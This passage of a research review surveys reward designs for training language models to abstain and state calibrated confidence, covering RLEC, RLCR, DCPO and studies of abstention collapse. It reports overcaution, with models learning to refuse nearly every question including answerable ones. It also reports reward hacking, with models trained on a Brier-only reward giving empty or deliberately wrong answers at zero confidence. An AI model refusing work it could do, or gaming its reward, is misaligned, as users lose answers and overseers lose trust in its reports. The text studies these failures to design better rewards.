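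Real groups contain more than two different forecasts, so the effect is weaker at first. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that when a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, normalisation hardly distorts the advantages. As the forecasts gather above 50%, rewards within a group vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the gains. This makes the forecasts more extreme, which increases the distortion.

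Bereket and Leskovec found a similar distortion when they calculated the advantages for a reward based on the Brier score, but they did not train a model with that reward. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket by searching dated news articles. They used a Brier reward and a logarithmic one, each with and without normalisation. With both rewards, normalisation made the forecasts worse on both scores, and the damage grew as training went on. Normalisation did not significantly change how often the outcome the model rated most likely came true. It mainly damaged calibration, again by making the model overconfident.

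This need not happen when an event has more than two possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues show that normalisation makes the model aim for a distorted set of probabilities. Each is the outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that they all add up to 1. An outcome with half the usual spread of rewards therefore gets double the weight. Depending on the spreads, the forecasts can become too extreme, too even, or tilted towards the wrong outcome.

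To refuse well, a model has to estimate the chance that its own answer is right, which is slightly different from forecasting an event. Responses to the same question can be right or wrong independently, so a group usually contains both outcomes, and the scores for both are divided by the same number. Che and colleagues put the remaining bias here at about 1/*G*, which is small for large groups. But if a model gives the same answer in every response, the responses are all right or all wrong together, like forecasts of a single event. I-don't-know training with normalised confidence scores could therefore still produce overconfidence on questions where a model consistently repeats one mistake.

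### Confidence targets in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in each question. This suggests training a model by varying the penalty, stating it in the prompt and matching the reward to it. Wu and colleagues tried this under the name Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a confidence target *t* at random between 0 and 1 and set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with standard GRPO.

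On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the model did not follow the target. It refused too often even at a target of 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, and often got fewer problems right than a model trained with a binary reward. At a target of 1, where it should have answered only if certain, it still gave wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues blamed a "noisy optimization landscape" created by mixing so many targets, and turned to other methods. Mohamadi's group offered a more pessimistic explanation, that one model lacks the capacity to serve every penalty. If either explanation were right, developers would have little reason to try again.

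He and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a simpler cause. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. Groups with all three outcomes were rare from the start and became rarer, and eventually most groups contained a single reward and had no effect on the model. The target was in the prompt and in the reward, but normalisation removed it from nearly every update. This also explains the excessive refusal at a target of 0, since the model learned one refusal rate from all the targets together and applied it to every target.

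Their own method, RLEC, omits the division by the standard deviation, so the penalties now have their full effect. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 points at a target of 0.1 and 9 points at a target of 0.9, so a few questions with high targets can dominate an update. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − *p*)^*b*, where *p* is the target and *b* is a number between 0 and 1.

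| Target *p* | Correct, *b* = 0 | Wrong, *b* = 0 | Correct, *b* = 1 | Wrong, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, so in both versions an ideal model answers when its chance of being right is above *p*. But the two versions train very differently. With *b* fixed at 0, the model quickly learned to tell the targets apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply between checkpoints. With *b* fixed at 1, training was more stable, but the model barely learned to tell the targets apart. With *b* fixed at 0.5, it learned to do so only late in training. He and colleagues chose to raise *b* steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model gets a strong signal early and smaller, steadier updates later.

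They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 examples, half mathematics problems and half HotpotQA questions, with targets between 0 and 0.9. Averaged across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. When they put the normalisation back and changed nothing else, the abstention rates for different targets became almost identical again. This is strong evidence that Wu and colleagues failed because of normalisation, and that a 4-billion-parameter model has enough capacity for the task.

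The model also lost little of its ability. With a target of 0, it got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with a binary reward. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, He and colleagues varied the target in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 responses per target. Abstention rose fairly smoothly with the target, and wrong answers fell much faster than correct ones. The trend continued up to a target of 0.95, beyond the range used in training.

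Still, a selective accuracy of 81% is well short of a target of 90%. The shortfall is concentrated in factual recall. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, selective accuracy met every target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the RLEC model fell short by an average of 38 percentage points over the ten targets tested, compared with 39 for the binary-reward model. With a larger model of 30 billion parameters, the shortfall was 37 points for both methods. RLEC did make the models abstain more on these questions, but the answers they still gave were hardly more reliable. Changing the prompt could make a model more cautious without helping it recognize which obscure facts it had right.

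Target-following is also hard to judge from He and colleagues' summary scores. They report broadly similar benchmark scores for every choice of *b*, even though one choice produced a model that hardly distinguished the targets. They take the similarity as a sign of robustness, but it suggests that the scores don't measure target-following, so the abstention rates at each target are better evidence.

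A developer could instead have the model state its confidence and use an outside rule to decide when to refuse. He et al. compared RLEC with RLCR, a method of this kind, by awarding 1 − *p* for a correct answer and −*p* for a wrong one at each target. RLEC scored lower than RLCR with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.214 against 0.235) and higher with the 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 against 0.236). These results are too close to settle which approach is better, though only RLEC lets a user change the model's caution through the prompt alone.

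### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Even without normalisation, a penalty may not work as intended. Che and colleagues describe a failure in which a model learns to refuse nearly every question, including those it could answer. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, does almost nothing to stop this.

Let *P* be the probability that the model answers a question, *v* the log-odds of answering, and *v*₀ the log-odds before training. Let *m* = (1 + λ)*q* − λ, the expected reward for answering, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty. Training then changes *v* at a rate proportional to

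*P*(1 − *P*)[*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

Inside the brackets, *m* is the effect of the reward and β(*v* − *v*₀) is the pull of the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) outside the brackets multiplies both. The same factor kept Granite from learning to abstain on MATH problems, which it almost always answered. Here the model almost never answers, so *P* and the factor are both close to 0, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty has much effect.

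Suppose a model initially answers 88% of the time and the KL penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.01. When the answer rate has fallen to 50%, the penalty's pull back toward the starting point is about 0.005. At an answer rate of 0.1%, the model is more than four times as far from its starting point in log-odds, but the pull is only about 0.00009, less than a fiftieth as strong.

The total penalty for refusing everything is also small. The usual KL penalty measures how unlikely the model's current responses were under the original model. If the original model refused 12% of the time, a model that always refuses receives a penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question. A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction, from the original model's responses, would grow without limit as answering became rarer. Che and colleagues show that this version would keep the model answering at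 least occasionally, but RLHF does not use it.

The collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average. The model must be able to choose abstention during training, as it can under every ternary reward. Finally, the decision to answer must depend on a signal that has a limited range and is shared by all questions, so that training on one question changes the model's willingness to answer another. Che and colleagues prove that, within the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For instance, if each question had its own log-odds, the model would learn to refuse the hard questions and answer the easy ones.

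A numerical example shows the effect of sharing. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82. Four in five training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of being answered correctly, and the rest are easy, with a 95% chance. Answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.73. Because the hard questions are also four times as common, they push the shared signal towards refusal about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering.

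A developer might not notice that the model has collapsed into refusing everything, because the reward curve looks like that of a successful run. If the model starts by answering everything, its average reward is about −2.36, and refusing everything raises it to 0. The best possible policy, which answers only the easy questions, would earn 0.15, so the collapse achieves 94% of the possible improvement. According to the theorem, the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time, so the curve also flattens out as developers expect.

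DAPO's sampling method does not prevent the collapse into abstention. When a model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and produce no update. DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until it finds groups whose responses receive different rewards. Che and colleagues prove that this makes the model collapse faster per update but at the same rate per response generated.

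#### The collapse in Qwen models

The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The training set resembled the example above, with a success rate between 15% and 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the other 20%. The threshold was 0.818. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. This let the researchers directly read the model's probability of answering. They trained all the model's parameters with RLOO, so group normalisation could not have caused the result.

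They then measured how often the model answered 500 other questions that it was very likely to get right. Before training, the median probability of answering was 1.000. After ten updates it was at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training when the researchers forced it to answer. They also sampled 256 forced answers per question. On 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, the model's accuracy stayed above the threshold at every check with 95% confidence.

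As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the same random numbers and KL penalty, but ignored the rewards from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. So the rewards from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones, as the theory predicts when all questions share a signal. At the end of the original runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty on answering was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108 at the same point.

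The result was better with Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained only once. This model already abstained often, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain, compared with 91% when it didn't. It too collapsed within ten updates, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. It began answering again between updates 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model was still declining roughly a third of the questions it should have answered.

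The theory allows for such a recovery. The shared signal can slowly learn to favour easy questions while the model is mostly refusing, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly the signal has to separate easy questions from hard ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs showed no sign of recovery after 8,000 updates. A developer who stopped training the larger model at update 5,000 could not have known that it was about to recover.

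#### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues address this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question, so its probability of answering can't fall to zero. A small added component estimates the chance that each answer is right. The reward combines a Brier score for this estimate with 2 points for a correct answer, so that the model can't increase its reward by giving predictably wrong answers. After training, a rule outside the model withholds any answer whose estimate is below the threshold.

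On the questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model, again in a single run, clearly avoided the collapse, with a coverage of 98%, an accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

The figures are weaker evidence of calibrated refusal. High coverage on answerable questions does not show that the model would decline unanswerable ones. If the accuracy and Brier figures refer to the same questions, a model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.21 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger one, almost exactly what the trained estimates achieved. The estimates may therefore have been right on average without separating correct answers from wrong ones. Che and colleagues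 say that the added component, which applies a simple linear formula to the model's internal state, limited the results.

There might be less drastic remedies. In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5, Che and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one that pulls the model's parameters directly back towards their starting values, a pull that does not vanish when the model stops answering. The model ended up answering 23% of questions when its confidence signal was moderately informative and 47% when it was very informative, close to the ideal 26% and 47%. With a weak signal, it still refused every question. They did not try this on a language model.

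#### How general the collapse is

Che and colleagues' experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it would. They used one family of models, short factual questions, and a training mixture built to meet the conditions. The model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, whereas chat models can reason before refusing and word the refusal freely. The theorem also assumes that different parameters control answers and refusals. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for both, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, and the only evidence for that case comes from the experiments.

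TruthRL is a counterexample, since it rewarded abstention in the same way and its models kept answering. Che and colleagues give two reasons for this. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so normalisation could not have distorted the penalty. Its training data, which the developers had selected and in some cases supplemented with retrieved documents, may also have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose points.

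The second reason fits Llama's results with documents, where the version trained with a binary reward got 52% of test questions right. It fits less well without documents, where that version got only 37% right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering everything would lose about 0.27 points per question on average, yet TruthRL's Llama answered just over half the questions. The training questions may have been easier than these test questions, but it seems more likely that the model could tell hard questions from easy ones well enough to treat them differently.

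The experiments by Jha's group support the same conclusion. With abstaining scored at 0.3, both of their models would have scored lower by answering every medical question than by refusing them all. Granite ended up refusing everything, which looks a lot like the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, but Qwen still answered most of the questions. When answering scores lower on average than refusing, a model therefore seems to be at risk of refusing everything, but it doesn't always do so.

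RLEC also let the model abstain during training, with penalties as high as 9, and did not collapse. Its mixture of targets may have prevented a collapse. By the end of training, when *b* is close to 1, answering earns *q* − *p* on average. The targets averaged about 0.4, so a model that gets 57% of questions right, as RLEC's did on the benchmarks, would gain about 0.17 points per question by answering everything.

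## Rewards for accurately stated confidence

Che and colleagues avoided the collapse into refusal by training a confidence estimate and letting an outside rule decide when to refuse. This works only if the reward is higher for accurate confidence than for inflated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) to meet this condition. They introduced it in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and later work often uses it as a baseline.

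### The RLCR reward

An RLCR model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)², and a wrong one earns −*c*². At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 if the answer is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong, compared with 0.51 and −0.09 at 30% confidence.

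If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

*q* − *q*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *q*)*c*² = *q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, *q*, so honesty earns the highest average reward, *q*². Because *q*² rises with *q*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an honest model earns 0.36 on average for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

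Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without group normalisation or a KL penalty. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they trained the same model with a binary reward and asked it for its confidence after it had answered. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the binary model's answers were right.

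The table shows each model's results on the kind of task it trained on and on unfamiliar tests. Ranking is again the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Accuracy: binary | RLCR | ECE: before training | Binary | Classifier | RLCR | Ranking: binary | Classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
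| Six unfamiliar tests, after HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Five unfamiliar tests, after mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the tasks it trained on and greatly reduced calibration error. The binary reward also reduced calibration error on those tasks, as accuracy rose, but increased it on unfamiliar tests. The confidence of the model trained with the binary reward was useless for deciding when to refuse, because it ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

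On mathematics, the classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and ranked the answers better. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tests and doesn't require running a second large model.

Much of RLCR's improvement came from getting the average confidence right. A model that stated 62% on every HotpotQA question would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. The size of the improvement also depended on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 with the binary reward to 0.23 with RLCR, while the ranking score rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

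The written analysis improved calibration, but the reward improved it more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the binary model's answers only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. To improve the analyses in mathematics, they also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised ranking on mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tests dropped to 43.8% because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

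### Why the reward needs both parts

Using the Brier score alone as the reward encourages a model to state its confidence accurately, but it also encourages wrong answers. A model that has probability *q* of being right, and states that probability as its confidence, receives −*q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is −0.21 when *q* is 30%. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence receives 0, the highest possible score.

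Damani and colleagues trained their binary-reward model further, using the Brier score alone as the reward. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score.

Adding the correctness reward changes the honest model's expected reward to *q*². Trying is then always worthwhile, because the alternative is to get 0 by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which the model can always do. But if the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative whenever *q* is below 0.5. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model.

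| Reward | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier score | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalises confident errors without limit, so a correctness reward of 1 can't always offset the penalty. Damani and colleagues tested it on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the model trained with RLCR made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA,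 however, the model trained with the logarithmic score got 59.5% right and showed no sign of this behaviour, so it is unclear whether the problem would arise on ordinary questions.

### Rewards that a model can game

It does arise on ordinary questions, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They considered every reward that pays *f*(*c*) for a correct answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one, and worked out when a model cannot gain by answering badly on purpose. They require that

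*f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* ≤ 0

at every confidence, and that *f* is at least as large as *g* as confidence approaches zero.

The equation ensures honesty by requiring that, when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, a slight increase in confidence gains as much from right answers as it loses from wrong ones, on average. The condition at zero confidence ensures effort. If the equation holds, an honest model's expected reward rises with *q* at the rate *f*(*q*) − *g*(*q*), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. This gap never shrinks as confidence grows, so a developer only has to check it at zero.

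Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2*c* more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence *c*, and this gap is never negative. With the doubled Brier score, the gap is 4*c* − 1, so a right answer earns less than a wrong one at any confidence below 25%. The binary reward also meets the conditions, but it doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately.

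Tan and colleagues tested these rewards without group normalisation. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, on the difficult mathematics set DeepMath, and on the hardest Big-Math problems. The "hybrid" reward, which meets the conditions, is *c* for a correct answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard | Big-Math: hard |
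|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% | 31.7% |

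On HotpotQA, training with the doubled Brier score instead of the binary reward led the model to give 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. This fits the theory well, since the model gave up mainly where it was unlikely to be right. Models that gave up sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, so the doubled score accidentally rewarded abstaining when the chance of being right was below 0.5.

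On DeepMath, the same reward made the model stop answering altogether, much like the collapse in Che's experiments. On Big-Math, it had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. The formula shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether the model will learn that behaviour in training. The easier Big-Math problems, most of which the model could solve, may have kept it answering the hard ones too.

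Tan and colleagues report that rewards meeting their conditions led to accuracy largely similar to the binary reward's. This holds for most of those rewards, but the hybrid lost 13 to 20 points on DeepMath. The conditions guarantee that a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, but they don't guarantee a large increase. At low confidence, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is only about half as large under the hybrid as under RLCR, which may have been too little to keep the model working on hard problems.

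#### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

All the rewards that strictly meet the conditions are maximised on average by stating the true probability, but they penalise errors in stated confidence differently. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a model trained with RLCR loses an average of 0.04 points by stating either 90% or 50%. Under the hybrid, it loses 0.13 by stating 90% and 0.05 by stating 50%, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to understate them. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise understatement more than overstatement.

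They ordered the rewards from overconfident to underconfident, with the binary reward first, RLCR in the middle and the hybrid last. Trained models mostly followed this order, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results. A developer who applies a fixed refusal threshold could therefore make a model more cautious by choosing a reward nearer the underconfident end, although the DeepMath results suggest that this can reduce accuracy.

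### Separating reasoning from confidence

Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2*c* more than a wrong one, where *c* is the model's stated confidence. The difference is therefore small on hard problems, where a calibrated model states low confidence. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01, a difference of 0.2, compared with 1 under a binary reward. This may be why Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy, mostly on the hardest tests.

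Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with several rewards. On MATH-500, the model trained with RLCR answered 90.2% of problems correctly, and the model trained with the binary reward answered 90.4%. On AIME 2024, they scored 32.8% and 42.5%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems, but RLCR also lost 5 points on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test.

Ma and colleagues have a different explanation. If a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, then an update that lowers its confidence also makes right answers less likely. Damani's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best policy, not how training gets there.

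The aims of correctness and calibration can interfere with each other. Suppose a group of four responses are all correct, three with 90% confidence and one with 10%. RLCR gives the first three 0.99 each and the last one 0.19, so the last one's advantage is −0.60 before any normalisation. Training then makes that whole response less likely, including the reasoning that led to the right answer, even though only the stated confidence was inaccurate.

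Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), therefore calculates two advantages. The reasoning and answer get an advantage based on correctness, and the words stating the confidence get one based on calibration. In the example, the reasoning would have an advantage of zero, and only the 10% would become less likely.

Models trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Models trained with the binary reward averaged 60.4%, or 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence, so some of RLCR's lower accuracy may come from having to state one. The clearest evidence for using separate advantages is that when DCPO used a single advantage for the whole response, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258.

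DCPO's confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the response's outcome (100% if correct, 0% if wrong) and the share of correct responses in its group. As Tan and colleagues point out, this is not a proper scoring rule, so it can reward a model for misstating its confidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, and the model earns the most by always stating 85%.

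Using only the group's share as the target would remove this incentive to exaggerate, but it raised the calibration error to 0.209. A target that is the same for every response to a question does not reward the model for distinguishing its good attempts from its bad ones. Losing that distinction seems to have hurt calibration more than the exaggeration did.

Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler separation. They took the model already trained with the binary reward and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but ranking was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that binary training had made the model a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. If so, developers should train both together, as DCPO does, while computing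 a separate advantage for each.

### One reward for every threshold

Wu and colleagues derived RLCR's reward differently. After failing to train a model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt, they had it state its confidence instead. They then considered a hypothetical rule that withholds the answer if the stated confidence is below a threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a withheld one 2*t* − 1. By the formula for the confidence threshold, answering then has a higher expected score than withholding when the chance of being right is above *t*.

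They did not know which threshold a user would want, so they averaged the score over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Suppose the model states 70% confidence. At thresholds below 0.7, which make up 70% of the range, the answer is given and contributes +0.7 if it is right and −0.7 if it is wrong. At the other 30%, the answer is withheld and the average score is 0.7, which contributes 0.21. The total is 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one, the same scores RLCR gives at 70% confidence.

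RLCR can therefore be seen as training a model for every level of caution at once, with equal weight on each. A developer who cares more about some thresholds can weight them more heavily. Tan and colleagues prove that any such weighting meets their conditions, under mild mathematical assumptions. Wu and colleagues tried one that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a bounded logarithmic score.

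Wu and colleagues also tested a method that needs no stated confidence. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of a response is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. They found this method to be a strong baseline.

They mainly measure success by how much refusing improves the ratio of right to wrong answers. They calculate the ratio across all thresholds, divide it by the ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.806 after training on mathematics, while GPT-5 scored 0.207. If the logarithms are natural, refusing multiplied the small model's ratio by about 2.2 and GPT-5's by about 1.2.

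The small model's answers weren't necessarily more reliable than GPT-5's. The measure leaves out the initial ratio, and a model that makes many errors has more to gain from refusing.

On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models, although it was trained only on mathematics and answered far fewer questions correctly. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the skill of judging one's own answers transfers between subjects. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that can answer few obscure questions correctly can achieve a low calibration error by stating low confidence on all of them.

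They extended the method to individual steps in a solution. Deleting a doubtful step from a proof would make the rest hard to follow, so they proposed highlighting it instead. They had no labels showing which steps were right, so they trained the confidence for each step on whether the final answer was correct. On BeyondAIME, this version scored 0.183 on the same measure, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

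### From stated confidence to refusal

The operator of a trained model can set the refusal threshold to suit the application, and a rule outside the model then substitutes "I don't know" for any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. If errors become more or less serious, the operator only has to change the threshold, whereas Mohamadi's group had to train a separate model for each penalty.

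The drawback is that the rule depends on how good the stated confidence is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence on 40 of them, 50% on another 40 and 20% on the last 20, and is right exactly that often. With a threshold of 75%, it answers 40 questions and gets 36 right. Another model has the same knowledge but states 60% every time. It is also perfectly calibrated, since it gets 60 of the 100 right, but the same threshold makes it refuse every question. For refusal, how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones matters as much as the calibration error, and RLCR's ranking scores of 0.60 to 0.69 mean that many right and wrong answers have similar confidence.

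The RLCR models' stated confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where it was off by 21 to 25 percentage points on average. A threshold of 80% may therefore give a selective accuracy well below 80%. Damani and colleagues also had the model answer the same question several times and added up the confidence it stated for each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar tests.

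An average over many tests can hide such problems or make a poor model look good. The binary-reward model stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it happened to get about 90% right.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a ternary reward that gave half a point for abstaining. When they told the ternary model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, it had a ranking score of 0.61 and a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA. They argue that a reward for abstaining teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. That is a fair point about stated confidence, but the test doesn't show which model refuses better, because the ternary model couldn't abstain as it had learned to.

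### Whether stated confidence measures correctness

Kumaran (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. A threshold on stated confidence instead assumes that the number estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

Kumaran tested eight released models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Think. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told about the next step. It was then given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran used the same ranking score to measure how well the stated confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the score was on average 0.16 higher for the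 choice than for correctness. When the probabilities of the answer tokens were used instead of stated confidence, the two scores were about equal.

This gap alone proves little, because it would appear in any model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, even if that confidence were a genuine estimate of its chance of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median score 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Part of these models' stated confidence therefore has little to do with whether they are right.

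He found a similar pattern inside Gemma 4. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal state just after it had answered, before it saw the question about abstaining, scored 0.94 at predicting whether it would abstain but only 0.66 at predicting whether its answer was correct. Pushing the internal state in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

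The evidence is less clear for the four reasoning models. Their stated confidence also predicted their choices better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 comparisons. But Kumaran acknowledges that a single token's probability is a poor measure of uncertainty after long reasoning, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where he could compare them. This makes it harder to say how much of the remainder is unrelated to the truth.

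The finding is a strong reason not to ask an ordinary model for its confidence and treat the answer as a probability. It also means agreement between a model's confidence and its refusals is not evidence that either is reliable, since both may come from the same readiness to commit to an answer. Reward models that score assured wording higher could contribute to that readiness, though Kumaran did not test its source.

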